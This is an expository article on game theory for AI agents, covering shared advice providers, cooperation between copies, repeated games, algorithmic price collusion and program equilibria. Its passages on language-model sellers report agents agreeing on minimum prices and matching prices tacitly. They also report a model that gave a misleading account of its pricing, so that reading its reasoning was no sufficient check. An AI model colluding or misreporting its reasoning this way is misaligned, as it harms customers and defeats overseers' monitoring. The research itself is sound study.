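The model starts from a *base game*, such as a single book swap, whose positions are called *roles*. In the swap, the roles are the owner of volume one and the owner of volume two. A very large population plays the base game in many separate matches at once, with opponents drawn at random. Each user follows one provider. Everybody knows what share of the users in each role follows each provider, but nobody knows which provider guides their opponent.

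A provider chooses what to tell its users in each role, and its payoff is the sum of theirs:

Uⱼ = Σᵢ Σₛ qᵢⱼ(s) · uᵢ(s).

Here uᵢ(s) is the payoff to role i when the players choose the combination s, and qᵢⱼ(s) is how often a role-i user of provider j ends up in a match with that combination.

Sharing a provider makes no difference if each provider guides only one role. Suppose one provider guides every owner of volume one and another guides every owner of volume two. If the first provider tells its users to keep their books, they gain no matter what the other owners do, and only the second provider's users lose. The first provider therefore has the same incentive Ana had. Shaki and colleagues prove that in this case the equilibrium outcomes are exactly the Nash equilibria of the base game, however many users each provider has.

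When a provider has users on both sides of a match, however, a user who keeps a book may be taking it from another of the provider's users. In online advertising, a bidding platform may already act for several advertisers that want the same slot. The platform has a reason not to bid its clients against one another, which is good for them and bad for the website selling the slot.

### Why the larger provider can do worse

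Shaki and colleagues work through a prisoner's dilemma in which mutual cooperation pays −2 each and mutual defection −4 each, while a lone cooperator gets −5 and the defector 0. One provider guides 90% of the users in each role and the other guides 10%. The small provider tells everybody to defect. The large one then has these options:

| Large provider's instructions | Its users' average payoff |
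| --- | --- |
| Both roles cooperate | 0.9 × (−2) + 0.1 × (−5) = −2.3 |
| One role cooperates, the other defects | (−5 − 0.4)/2 = −2.7 |
| Both roles defect | −4 |

The large provider does best by telling all its users to cooperate, since they mostly meet one another. The small provider's users also mostly meet cooperators, so they average 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × (−4) = −0.4 by defecting, compared with −2 if they cooperated. The only equilibrium is for the large provider's users to cooperate and the small provider's to defect. Both groups do better than the −4 they would get if all the users chose for themselves, but the small provider's users gain 3.6 on average and the large provider's only 1.7. Shaki and colleagues prove that in any prisoner's dilemma with payoffs ordered like these, the larger provider's users do worse on average than the smaller provider's once the larger provider's share is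 big enough. With the payoffs used here, the arrangement remains an equilibrium as long as the large provider has at least 60% of the users.

The result depends heavily on users following the advice they are given. A user of the large provider who ignored the advice and defected would average −0.4 instead of −2.3, and so would one who switched to the small provider. The model rules out both by assuming that users obey and that the shares are fixed. Shaki and colleagues defend obedience as an approximation, citing a study in which participants agreed with ChatGPT's incorrect answer in 9 of 13 cases. But a person can accept a wrong answer without noticing it, whereas users could easily find out that a rival's customers were doing better. The assumption better fits software agents with little capacity to reason for themselves.

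It's also unclear why a provider would maximise its users' total payoff. Shaki and colleagues accept that developers now mostly optimise AI models for individual responses, and they present their game-theoretic model as a possible future. They suggest that training on users' feedback could move AI models towards this objective. It could also move them away from it, because the user whose assistant defects gets the better result and presumably gives the better rating.

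In other games, a larger provider does better. Suppose three roles each choose 0 or 1, and those in the majority split a prize of 100. The two providers again have 90% and 10% of the users, and each tosses a coin to decide which number to give all its users. Everyone gets 33.3 when the coins agree, but when they disagree, the large provider's users are nearly always in the majority. Overall, the large provider's users average 34.67 and the small provider's users average 21.33.

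The users of a medium-sized provider can also earn the most on average. In a third game, ten roles each pick a number from 1 to 100, and a prize of 100 goes to any group of exactly four that picks the same number (two such groups split it). Three providers guide five, four and one of the roles. In the equilibrium that Shaki and colleagues describe, their users average 9.998, 12.25 and 0 respectively. The provider with five roles can also form a group of four, but its fifth user wins nothing.

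### Finding out which provider broke the deal

Providers that meet repeatedly can punish one another for breaking an agreement, but only if they can tell who broke it. Shaki and colleagues show how this can be impossible, using the example of a heist. A planner, a burglar and a driver each name one of the other two as the culprit. If each is named once, all get 0. If two of them name the third, the third gets −2.1 and the other two get 1 each. Each of three providers guides 80% of the users in one role and 10% of the users in each of the other two. The providers agree that planners will name burglars, burglars will name drivers and drivers will name planners. If 1% of burglars then name the planner instead, any of the three providers could be responsible, because each guides at least 10% of the burglars.

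The solution is to review the providers in turn. At secret, random times, the provider under review makes a test move, telling all its users in each role to give the same answer. Suppose it guides 10% of the burglars. If 11% of burglars change their answer during a test, someone else must have caused the extra 1%, so the other providers clear the one under review and move on to the next. A cheating provider never gets cleared this way, because nobody else adds to its changes. If changes come more often than the tests should, the others punish the provider under review. In the heist, they can hold its average payoff to −0.59 or less, compared with 0 for keeping to the cycle.

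With this method, Shaki and colleagues prove a *folk theorem*, a result about which outcomes repeated play can sustain. It covers any payoffs that the providers could jointly produce and that give each one more than the others could force it down to. If the discount factor is close enough to 1, the providers have strategies that come as close as we like to those payoffs, and none of them can gain more than a tiny amount by deviating. Mutual cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma is one such outcome, so even the small provider can have a reason to cooperate. The theorem also allows many worse outcomes, and the proof requires that the providers know one another's shares, or at least the probabilities of different shares.

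### Copies that each decide for themselves

A guidance provider makes one decision for all its users, but two agents running on the same model can also decide separately, each pursuing only its own operator's interests. Suppose Ana's and Ben's agents are copies of one program and both know it. *Foundations of Cooperative AI* (Conitzer and Oesterheld, 2023) sets out an argument for cooperating with a copy. Ben's agent will probably make the same decision as Ana's, so Ana's agent can expect a payoff of 3 from mutual sending if it sends the book and 1 from mutual keeping if it keeps it, and should therefore send it.

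The copies don't have to be perfect. If the other agent makes the same choice with probability r, the expected payoff is 3r for sending and r + 5(1 − r) = 5 − 4r for keeping. Sending is better when r is above 5/7, or about 71%.

This argument fails under *causal decision theory*, which judges an option by what it would cause. Ana's agent has no effect on what Ben's agent does, so let s be the probability that Ben's agent sends, whichever option Ana's agent chooses. Sending then has an expected payoff of 3s, and keeping has an expected payoff of 5s + (1 − s) = 1 + 4s, which is always higher. The argument holds under *evidential decision theory*, which judges an option by what the agent should expect on learning that it had chosen it.

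In the causal calculation described in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2015), the agent represents the situation as a graph of causes, cuts the links between its choice and whatever produced it, and sets the choice to each option in turn. If two identical programs always give the same output for the same input, this removes the connection between their choices. The agent then considers the payoff of 5 for keeping while its copy sends, which can't happen. A defender of causal decision theory can reply that the copy's choice is still outside the agent's control. According to *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (2023), even some variants of causal decision theory recommend cooperating with an identical agent, an idea that Douglas Hofstadter called superrationality in 1983.

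The dispute between causal and evidential decision theory goes back to the philosopher Robert Nozick in 1969, and Conitzer and Oesterheld don't settle it. They argue that it matters more for software than for people, because people copy software all the time and different operators may well use copies of the same agent. They also point out that philosophers have written little about how to build an agent that follows either theory. An agent's behaviour may depend more on its training than on which argument is right. For example, softmax Q-learning, a standard method of learning by trial and error, tends to produce causal behaviour, while some other methods produce behaviour closer to evidential decision theory.

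One way to avoid the dispute is to ask what the designers should do. In *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2022), two designers each submit an agent, and the agents see only a number that measures how different they are. In one example, each agent gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. Each designer chooses a threshold, and her agent cooperates if the measured difference is at or below that threshold. The measured difference is the gap between the two thresholds plus a random error between 0 and 1.

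If both designers choose a threshold of 1, their agents always cooperate. If one designer lowers hers to 0.75, her agent defects half the time, which raises her payoff by 0.5. But the gap between the thresholds has grown to 0.25, so the other agent defects a quarter of the time, which lowers her payoff by 0.75. She does better to leave her threshold at 1, and this reasoning relies only on ordinary causal effects. But mutual defection is also an equilibrium, and agents may well learn it instead. In a more complicated version of the game, neural networks that started from random settings generally learned to defect, and none of 26 runs produced a cooperative result. When the researchers first trained the networks to do well against copies of themselves and against random opponents, 26 of 28 runs ended in partial cooperation.

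An agent may also not know which copy it is. Conitzer and Oesterheld describe a regulator that wants to stop a harmful trading strategy but can't detect it in the live market, so it runs copies of trading agents in a simulated market and charges real fines there. Suppose the strategy earns $100 in the live market, the fine is $250, and the regulator simulates half of all agents once. An agent that always uses the strategy loses $25 on average, because it earns $100 and pays an average of $125 in fines.

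To work this out without knowing which copy it is, an agent needs the probability that it is the simulated one. One view puts this at 1/3, because the agent could be in any of three situations: live with no simulation, live with a simulation, or simulated. Another puts it at 1/4, because the chance of any simulation is 1/2 and the agent would then be equally likely to be either copy. A causal reasoner who uses 1/3 expects to lose about $17 and avoids the strategy, but one who uses 1/4 expects to gain $12.50 and adopts it. An evidential reasoner who uses 1/4 also avoids the strategy, because it assumes its choice applies to both copies and so correctly expects to lose $25. This fits Conitzer and Oesterheld's observation that each way of assigning probabilities tends to give good decisions only with the matching decision theory.

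### How alike agents on one model act

The argument for cooperating with a copy assumes that copies will act alike, and evidence suggests that language-model agents often do. Anthropic's 2026 report on multiagent systems gives several examples. When agents on the same model came online together to build a game, 18 of 30 gave their branch of the code the same name, "mvp-game-loop". Agents that could write fiction on any subject repeatedly chose the title "The Cartographer's Last Commission".

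Acting alike didn't make the agents cooperate in a repeated prisoner's dilemma where they could communicate. They all settled on the same strategy and defected at the same time, which lowered their rewards. The argument for cooperation works only if an agent notices the similarity and takes it into account when choosing.

Similarity between agents is directly harmful when they need to do different things. Anthropic had agents manage job queues on a system with limited capacity and no other way to coordinate. The agents set up programs that asked for a place 30 times a second. In one run, the system received 2.4 million job requests and accepted 117. Only chance can make copies with the same instructions and information choose differently, but a guidance provider could have given each agent its own turn. Anthropic expects agents in real use to vary more, because they will have different backgrounds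 and won't all be Claude models.

Which model the agents share also matters a great deal. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) had 25 models play 38 games. In a ten-round prisoner's dilemma, cooperation rates ranged from 1.5% to 71.5%. Anthropic's models cooperated 69–72% of the time and Google's 8–57%.

There is less evidence that models reason about copies as the argument recommends. Long and Teplica (2025), in *The AI in the Mirror*, had pairs of models play 20 rounds of a public goods game. In each round a model could put up to 10 points into a shared pot, and every point returned 0.8 to each player. Some prompts described the opponent as "another AI agent", and others falsely told the model that it was playing against itself. A model that accepted the argument for cooperating with a copy should have contributed more when told this.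 GPT-4o contributed 3.0 points more per round when both players were instructed to maximise their own payoff, but 2.3 points less when both were instructed to put collective welfare first. When Long and Teplica reworded the prompts and stopped asking for reasons, the differences shrank to 0.1 more and 0.5 less. These are old models, and their sensitivity to wording makes it hard to conclude that they have any settled view about copies.

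### People whose partners may use AI

People may also change their behaviour when they think others are getting advice from AI. *Cooperation and Coordination When Others May Use AI* (Atella-Suri and Kube, 2026) tested this with 241 participants at the University of Bonn. It mainly compared two groups of about 80 people who weren't allowed to use AI. One group knew that the ban applied to everybody, and the other knew that some of their partners might be using AI.

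Participants first played a public goods game in groups of four. Each had 20 tokens, and every token contributed returned 0.4 to each member, so the giver lost 0.6 but the group gained. Average contributions were 9.53 tokens when nobody could use AI and 7.39 when others might, a fall of about 22%. In the second game, each person chose how many of 20 hours to put into a joint project that paid everybody 1.6 times the lowest number chosen. Possible AI use lowered effort here too, from 12.62 hours to 10.4. Atella-Suri and Kube had predicted an increase, because a good adviser would see that everyone gains if all choose 20. Neither result is very strong (p = 0.042 and 0.031).

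Participants felt less close to partners who might be using AI. In the public goods game, they also thought that others would consider a smaller contribution appropriate. Their willingness to match what others gave changed less. The share who gave more when others gave more was 73% without AI and 80% with it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. However, participants matched increases somewhat less strongly when others might use AI.

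Earlier work partly agrees. In an experiment with 3,552 people, Dvorak, Stumpf and colleagues (2024, *Generative AI Triggers Welfare-Reducing Decisions in Humans*) found that people trusted and cooperated less when AI made their partner's decision. But Atella-Suri and Kube note that this happened only when people knew about the AI, not when they were unsure, which is hard to reconcile with their own result. The effect may also fade as people see what their partners do. Mutzner, Yasseri and Rauhut (2026, *Normative Equivalence in human–AI Cooperation*) found that cooperation in a repeated public goods game depended on how group members behaved, not on whether they were human or AI.

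Participants had good reason to be unsure what advice an AI would give. Atella-Suri and Kube put the joint-project decision to two chatbots 100 times each. ChatGPT 5.3 Instant recommended 0 hours in 81 runs, and Gemini 3 Fast recommended all 20 hours in 95 runs. Four people who all follow Gemini's usual advice earn 32 coins each, while four who all follow ChatGPT's earn 20 each. If three follow Gemini and one follows ChatGPT, the three earn nothing and the fourth earns 20.

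## Repeated play, cooperation and price collusion

Two agents that expect to meet again can reward or punish each other for what the other did last time, whether or not they run on the same model. Suppose Ana and Ben keep buying two-volume novels and their agents play the book swap every month. Game theorists label the temptation payoff T (here 5), the reward R (3) and the punishment P (1).

### How much the future has to matter

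Let each agent send until the other keeps, and then keep forever. Game theorists call this strategy *grim trigger*. If both agents follow it, each gets R every month, and with a discount factor of γ this is worth R + γR + γ²R + … = R/(1 − γ). An agent that keeps instead gets T once and P in every later month. Sending is at least as good when

R/(1 − γ) ≥ T + γP/(1 − γ), which simplifies to γ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

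In the book swap, the threshold is (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 1/2. An agent with γ = 0.9 expects a total of 30 from sending and 14 from keeping. With γ = 0.4 it expects 5 from sending and about 5.67 from keeping, so cooperation breaks down.

The threat has to be one that an agent would carry out. This one is, because an agent whose partner will keep forever can do no better than keep as well. Strategies that remain best responses after every possible history form a *subgame perfect equilibrium*.

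The discount factor can also stand for the chance of another round. If the agents know that the twelfth swap is the last, both will keep in that swap. Their choices in the eleventh then cannot affect the twelfth, so they keep in the eleventh too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier swap. If there is always a 90% chance of another swap, the agents never know which swap is the last, and the condition above applies with γ = 0.9.

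Milder punishments sustain cooperation only if agents are more patient. Tit-for-tat, which sends in the first month and then copies the other agent's last move, did very well in the computer tournaments that the political scientist Robert Axelrod ran around 1980. An agent that keeps once against tit-for-tat and then goes back to sending gets 5 and 0 in those two months instead of 3 and 3. Keeping once is unprofitable only if 3 + 3γ is more than 5, so γ has to be above 2/3.

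Repetition can support other outcomes besides mutual sending. The folk theorem for guidance providers is a version of a much older result that game theorists knew before anyone published a proof. In the older version, the players can see who cheated, so if γ is close enough to 1, an equilibrium can exactly match any feasible average payoffs that give each player more than its guaranteed minimum.

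In the book swap, each agent can guarantee itself 1 by always keeping, so the agents could settle on 3 each, or on a pattern in which Ben's agent sends every month and Ana's sends every second month. Ana then averages 4 and Ben 1.5. With γ = 0.9, this pattern is an equilibrium if any departure from it makes both agents keep forever, because Ben's agent does better under the pattern than it would getting 1 every month. Keeping forever from the start is also an equilibrium. Because the theory allows all of these outcomes, it predicts very little about two particular agents unless we also know how they came to expect one pattern and not another.

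### Lost parcels and hidden moves

Repetition supports cooperation less well when agents can't tell what the others did. Suppose one parcel in twenty gets lost. Both agents can see from the tracking service that a parcel hasn't arrived, but not whether anybody posted it. The payoffs are averages that already allow for these losses. The chance that at least one of two parcels goes missing is 9.75% a month, so two grim-trigger agents that both want to cooperate will switch permanently to keeping after about ten months on average. With γ = 0.9, each agent's expected total falls from 30 to about 20.7.

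The agents do better if they keep their books for two months after a parcel goes missing and then start posting again. Each then expects about 27.1, and neither gains by cheating. One month of punishment would be too short even if no parcels got lost, because a cheater would gain 2 and lose only 0.9 × 2 = 1.8. The agents must carry out the punishment even though each can work out that the other probably did post its book, because if they ignored missing parcels, each would gain by keeping its own book.

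### Four ways to support cooperation

Agents that never meet the same partner twice need a reason other than repeated play to cooperate. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared repetition with three alternatives, using six language models and four games: the prisoner's dilemma, the traveller's dilemma, a public goods game and a trust game.

Under *reputation*, an agent gets a new partner each round and can see how that partner behaved before. Under *mediation*, an agent can hand its decision to a third party whose plan everybody knows. In the book swap, the mediator could send both books if both agents delegate, and keep the book of an agent that delegates alone. An agent then never loses by delegating. Under *contracts*, the agents agree on payments that depend on what they do. If an agent that keeps its book has to pay 2.5 to one that sends its book, sending becomes dominant,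 as it did with the marketplace's deposit.

Tewolde and colleagues prove that all four supports can sustain any outcome that every player prefers to some equilibrium of the original game. For supports that rely on later rounds, this holds as long as another round is likely enough. In practice, the supports produced very different results. In the table, 0% is the payoff if everybody defects and 100% is the payoff if everybody cooperates. The last column comes from a simulation in which models that earned more gradually replaced those that earned less.

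| Support | All six models equally common | After better earners take over |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 7% | 2% |
| Repetition | 59% | 99% |
| Reputation, partner's own record | 32% | Not simulated |
| Reputation, with records of the partner's past partners | 23% | Not simulated |
| Mediation | 70% | 100% |
| Contracts | 80% | 100% |

Without support, the recent models nearly always defected. Earlier studies had found that models with stronger reasoning cooperate less in such games, but here the recent models that didn't use extended reasoning defected too. Only GPT-4o, from 2024, cooperated about half the time in most of the games. All the models were instructed to maximise their own points, so defecting was the right choice in a single round. For the same reason, they cooperated when a support made cooperating earn them more points, and most of the reasons they gave mentioned their own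 payoffs.

Repetition supported cooperation about equally well in the prisoner's dilemma whether the chance of another round was 0.7, 0.8 or 0.9. The theory predicts this, because the payoffs in that game (3, 2, 1 and 0) put the threshold for sustaining cooperation at 1/2. The results for reputation are harder to reconcile with the theory. Models cooperated more when another round was less likely, and they cooperated less with partners that had cooperated in the previous round than with partners that had no record. Showing models what their partner's previous opponent had done also made them cooperate less, although this information should help them distinguish an agent that punished a defector from one that defected without provocation.

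Under mediation and contracts, the agents wrote the proposals themselves and voted on them, and one good proposal was often enough to get everybody to cooperate. Contracts divided the gains unevenly: Gemini 3 Flash without reasoning earned 114% of the full-cooperation payoff and Claude Sonnet 4.5 only 56%. The experiment's software enforced every contract, but agents with anonymous or foreign operators may have nobody to do that. For them the 59% from repetition is probably a better guide, since repetition requires only that the agents recognise each other and expect to meet again. Tewolde and colleagues left the study of agents that can read each other's programs for later work.

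### How the same threat keeps prices high

Cooperation between competing sellers is usually bad for their customers. In a *Bertrand game*, sellers set prices at the same time and buyers choose the cheapest. Suppose two sellers can each buy lamps for $10, and 100 customers a week will pay up to $20 for one. If both sellers charge $20, they split the customers and earn $500 each. If one cuts its price to $19.99, it gets all the customers and earns $999. Both sellers have this incentive to undercut at any price well above $10, so if they compete for only one week, the price falls to about $10.

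Now suppose the sellers compete every week. Both charge $20, and if either undercuts, both charge $10 from then on. T is about 1,000, R is 500 and P is 0, so the high price can last if γ is at least 1/2. With n sellers, R is 1,000/n and the threshold rises to 1 − 1/n, which is 2/3 for three sellers and 7/8 for eight. This is one reason economists expect collusion to be harder in markets with many sellers. But sellers that change their prices daily can easily meet even the higher threshold, because at 5% interest a year, a delay of one day corresponds to a discount factor of about 0.9999. Settling on a price without talking and noticing when somebody undercuts it are harder for them.

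Sellers may also differ in patience. In the model of *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026), which concerns sellers that run on language models, the less patient seller has more reason to undercut. With γ = 0.9 for one lamp seller and 0.4 for the other, the second will undercut if they split the customers equally. It would hold back if it had at least 60% of the customers, while the first needs only 10%. The two could therefore still collude if they found a way to divide the market unevenly.

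A seller that sees only its own sales can't tell whether they fell because a rival secretly cut its price or because demand was weak. The economists Edward Green and Robert Porter showed in 1984 that colluding firms in this position may have to fight price wars when demand is weak, even though none of them has cheated.

Economists call it *tacit collusion* when sellers use such threats to keep prices high without an agreement. Antitrust law mostly targets explicit agreements, so it matters whether pricing software can learn to collude tacitly without being told to.

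### Sellers that learn by trial and error

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, tested this with sellers that used Q-learning. A Q-learning program keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the long-run value of charging price a in situation s, and after each round it updates that estimate:

Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) · Q(s, a) + α · [π + γ · max Q(s′, a′)].

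Here π is the round's profit, s′ is the new situation, the maximum is over the prices a′ that the seller could charge next, and α sets how fast new experience replaces old. In the experiment, the situation was the pair of prices from the previous round, and each seller had 15 prices to choose from. The sellers chose at random at first and relied more and more on their estimates.

The products differed slightly, so a seller that charged more than its rival still kept some customers. With a cost of 1 per unit, the one-shot equilibrium price was 1.47 and the monopoly price, which maximises the sellers' joint profit, was 1.92. On a scale where each seller earns 22.3 at the equilibrium price and 33.8 at the monopoly price, a seller that undercuts a rival charging 1.92 can earn about 41.2 for one round. The threshold for γ is therefore (41.2 − 33.8)/(41.2 − 22.3), or about 0.39. Calvano and colleagues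 set γ at 0.95, above this threshold.

Pairs of sellers captured 70–90% of the extra profit that a monopoly would have made. At the settings that Calvano and colleagues examined most closely, two sellers captured 85%, three captured 64% and four captured 56%. They then forced one of two sellers to cut its price for one round. The other seller cut its price too, and prices usually took five to seven rounds to recover. In more than 95% of cases, the cut left the first seller worse off overall. When Calvano and colleagues lowered γ to 0.35, where the threat of retaliation should no longer work, the sellers captured only 16% of the extra profit, and most of that could have come from the limited choice of prices. This is good evidence that the threat had kept prices up.

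However, at one mid-range setting, the programs needed an average of 850,000 rounds to settle, or 97 years of hourly price changes, although prices began to rise much earlier. Arnoud den Boer, Janusz Meylahn and Maarten Pieter Schinkel argue in *Artificial Collusion* (2026) that Q-learning finds collusive equilibria only on timescales too long to matter to a firm. They also object that the experiments commit competitors to using the same algorithm.

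### Collusion or failed learning

High prices can also come from bad learning. Two identical programs that always try the same price at the same time will never learn that undercutting is profitable. In a 2008 experiment in which sellers chose quantities, short-sighted programs with no memory, which can't punish a rival, restricted output even more than far-sighted programs with a memory. *Algorithmic collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2023) confirms that programs sometimes arrive at high prices in markets where collusion is impossible by design. Whether the collusion is genuine depends on how much the programs experiment and how they do it.

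Customers pay the same whether high prices rest on threats of retaliation or on a pricing program's failure to learn, but prices that rest on threats should last longer. A firm whose program has failed to learn would gain by buying a better one that undercuts its rival. If the rival would retaliate, the better program would leave the price unchanged.

Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats*, found a third possibility, in which neither seller's program contains a threat and both sellers do well. One seller uses a *no-regret* algorithm, which in the long run earns about as much as the best fixed price would have. The other draws its prices at random from a fixed list and ignores what the first one does. For example, suppose a buyer will pay up to $10, prices are in whole dollars, and the goods cost the sellers nothing. The second seller charges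 $4 half the time and $10 the other half. The first seller could always make the sale at $3, but it earns $4.50 on average by charging $9 and selling half the time, so it learns to charge $9. On average, the second seller earns $2 and the buyer pays $6.50. If competition had pushed both prices down to $1, each seller would have earned 50 cents on average.

Arunachaleswaran and colleagues prove a similar result for every no-regret algorithm. If one seller uses such an algorithm and the other earns at least what it would by pricing at random, both get at least a fixed share of the monopoly revenue. They also show that some such pairs of algorithms are in equilibrium, meaning neither seller would gain by switching. But when both sellers use common kinds of no-regret algorithm in the simple Bertrand game, prices fall to the competitive level.

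Hartline (2026), in *Clarification of 'Algorithmic Collusion without Threats'*, replies that this outcome isn't competitive but isn't collusion either, because collusion requires at least two participants. The first seller is only learning the best response to the demand it faces, as any good pricing program should. That seems right about who is to blame, but the buyer still pays $6.50. Hartline accepts that a regulator may find it hard to tell a seller manipulating the market from one just pricing carelessly, and concludes that regulation has to cover both.

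### Language models as sellers

Language models are already trained when they start setting prices, so the objection about slow learning doesn't apply to them. *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024) tested pairs of competing GPT-4 sellers for 300 rounds in a market like the one Calvano and colleagues used. The sellers had plain instructions to maximise long-run profit. They saw past prices and their own sales, profits and notes, but couldn't communicate with each other.

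Fish and colleagues compared two sets of instructions for AI sellers, and both led to prices above the one-shot equilibrium. The first set repeated that profit came first, and it produced profits close to a monopoly's. The second mentioned that pricing below a competitor usually sells more, and it led to lower prices. When sellers with different instructions competed, the one told about undercutting earned more. An operator who expects a rival to use the first set therefore has a reason to choose the second, although both would earn more if both used the first.

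To test whether fear of retaliation kept prices up, Fish and colleagues rewound old runs and replaced a seller's notes with a sentence about avoiding a price war. The seller then charged substantially more. They also told sellers to prefer earlier profits to later ones, but the average price hardly changed (1.685 versus 1.689). Less patience should make collusion harder, but this is a weak test of the theory because the instruction gave no discount factor (γ), and even a seller with γ = 0.99 prefers earlier profits.

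Fish and colleagues repeated the GPT-4 experiment with the newer GPT-5.2 in February 2026. The average price was 1.79, and the sellers captured about 43% of the extra profit a monopoly would have made.

Anthropic tested larger markets in 2026, with three to eight agents that all paid the same wholesale price and each tried to maximise its own profit. When the agents had a private channel, they started colluding almost immediately, and by round 3 they had explicitly agreed on minimum prices. In the first round, one of them wrote that "a price war just burns everyone's margin". When Anthropic removed every direct channel, the agents used a public listings board to match one another's prices to the penny. Anthropic counts this as collusion too, but sellers with the same costs would also charge the same price if they competed fiercely. Distinguishing collusion from competition requires knowing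 how far the price stayed above the wholesale price, which Anthropic doesn't report.

There is also some evidence from real markets. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026) cites a study of German petrol stations in which profit margins rose after both firms in a local market adopted pricing software, but not when only one did. This is what we would expect if the programs were responding to each other. It also cites research in which prices rose for all sellers when only some adopted faster pricing technology, so a price rise after firms adopt software doesn't necessarily mean the software has learned to collude.

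A merchant who wants to avoid collusion can't rely on asking the model. When Fish and colleagues asked GPT-4 whether it would lead them into a cartel, it said it wouldn't. The reasoning a model writes before setting a price is more informative, but Lee and Park (2026) tested nine models in *Faithful yet Collusive* and concluded that reading this reasoning isn't a sufficient safeguard on its own. The most collusive model accurately reported that it meant to cooperate but gave a misleading account of how it set its prices. The model with the most accurate account still charged more than the one-shot equilibrium price, whether it had one competitor or two.

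## Agents that can read each other's programs

An agent whose whole strategy is a short program is easier to check than one that only states its reasoning, because the program's text determines what the agent does. In a *program game*, each player submits a program instead of choosing a move. Each program takes the other programs' texts as input and outputs its player's move. A *program equilibrium* is a Nash equilibrium of this game, and it can sustain cooperation between players who meet only once.

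### A program that recognises its twin

Tennenholtz started from an idea of von Neumann's, that a computer program is both a set of instructions and a file that other programs can read. Tennenholtz (2004), in *Program Equilibrium*, has the players submit programs to a shared computer. For the book swap, Ana and Ben could each submit this one:

*If the other program is identical to this one, send. Otherwise, keep.*

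The texts match, so both programs send and each owner gets 3. If Ben submits anything else, Ana's program keeps her book, and Ben gets 1 by keeping or 0 by sending, so he can't gain by switching. Keeping dominates sending in the ordinary game because Ben can change his move without changing Ana's, but here changing his program also changes her move. This effect is causal, so the result doesn't depend on the disputed argument for cooperating with a copy.

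Tennenholtz also proved a folk theorem for a single round. The players can sustain any payoffs they could get by choosing their strategies independently, as long as each player gets at least the minimum that the others could hold it to. They all submit the same program, which lists a strategy for each player and a punishment for each player who might deviate. If only one player's program text differs, the other players' programs carry out the punishment for that player.

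The programs' weakness is that they compare text rather than behaviour. If Ben's copy contains one extra space, the comparison fails, both programs keep, and each owner gets 1. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) makes the same point about adding a comment, which doesn't change what a program does. Two companies that had the same idea but used different programming languages would never cooperate. They could exchange lists of approved programs, but a list covers only the programs somebody thought to include.

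### Proving that the other program will cooperate

*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) replaces comparing the programs' texts with searching for a proof. Its program, FairBot, cooperates if it can prove that the other program will cooperate with it, and otherwise defects. FairBot's proofs use Peano arithmetic, a standard set of axioms about whole numbers, which can describe programs because any text can be encoded as a number. If these axioms prove only true statements, FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it, so no program can exploit it.

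The outcome is less obvious when two FairBots meet. Each sends only if it can prove that the other does, so both sending and both keeping seem equally consistent. Löb's theorem, a result in logic from 1955, settles the matter. It shows that even a reliable system of axioms can prove "if S has a proof, then S is true" only when it can also prove S itself.

Let A be the statement that Ana's FairBot sends and B the statement that Ben's does.

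1. If A has a proof, Ben's program finds it and sends, so B is true.
2. If B has a proof, Ana's program finds it and sends, so A is true.
3. A proof of "A and B" would yield a proof of each part. So if "A and B" has a proof, "A and B" is true.
4. Steps 1 to 3 use only elementary logic and the texts of the programs, so Peano arithmetic can prove the conclusion of step 3.
5. By Löb's theorem, Peano arithmetic can therefore prove "A and B" itself.

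Both programs find the proofs they need, and both send. The programs may be written in different languages and even use different axioms. No real program can search through infinitely many proofs, but Barasz and colleagues point out that a FairBot with a large enough limit on proof length also cooperates with itself. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem* proves a version of the theorem for programs with such limits.

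FairBot also cooperates with a program that always cooperates, which gives its owner 3 when defecting would have given 5. Barasz and colleagues therefore designed PrudentBot, which also requires a proof that the other program would defect against one that always defects. PrudentBot cooperates with itself and with FairBot but defects against programs that always cooperate. The second proof needs an extra axiom, that Peano arithmetic is consistent, which Peano arithmetic can't prove about itself. The axiom is needed because FairBot defects against a program that always defects only when its search for a proof of cooperation fails, and proving that the search must fail requires assuming consistency.

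Small changes in wording can reverse the result. Suppose one program keeps unless it finds a proof that the other sends, and its opponent sends unless it finds a proof that the other keeps. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) solved the open problem of what happens when they meet. Exchanging the words "send" and "keep" turns each program into the other and every proof into another of the same length, so the two programs must make opposite moves. The first never sends to a program that keeps, so it keeps, while the second sends and loses its book.

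### Running the other program

*Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) points out that it may be impossible to prove anything useful about what another agent will do if that agent is a large neural network. A program could instead run the other agent's program and copy its move, but if both programs did this, they would keep running each other forever.

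*Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) avoids this with a program that, with a small probability ε, cooperates without running the other program. Otherwise, it simulates how the other program would act towards it and copies that action. When two such programs meet, Ana's program runs Ben's, which runs Ana's again, and so on until one of them sends without running the other. Each program further up the chain copies that move, so both agents always send. With ε = 0.05, the chain contains 19 simulations on average.

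A larger ε saves computing time but gives the other player more to gain from cheating. Suppose Ben submits a program that sends with probability p when it faces Ana's. Hers then sends with probability s = ε + (1 − ε)p, and Ben's expected payoff is

3ps + 5(1 − p)s + (1 − p)(1 − s) = 1 + 4ε + (3 − 5ε)p − (1 − ε)p².

Ben gets 3 if his program always sends and 1 + 4ε if it always keeps, so always keeping is no better as long as ε is at most 1/2. But occasional keeping is harder to deter. With ε = 0.4, a program that sends five times out of six gets him about 3.02. Always sending is Ben's best choice only if ε is at most 1/3.

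Tit-for-tat needs a discount factor of at least 2/3 in the same game. The thresholds match because the chance of another simulation, 1 − ε, corresponds to the chance of another round, which the discount factor represents. Oesterheld compares his program to tit-for-tat because both start by cooperating and then copy the other player.

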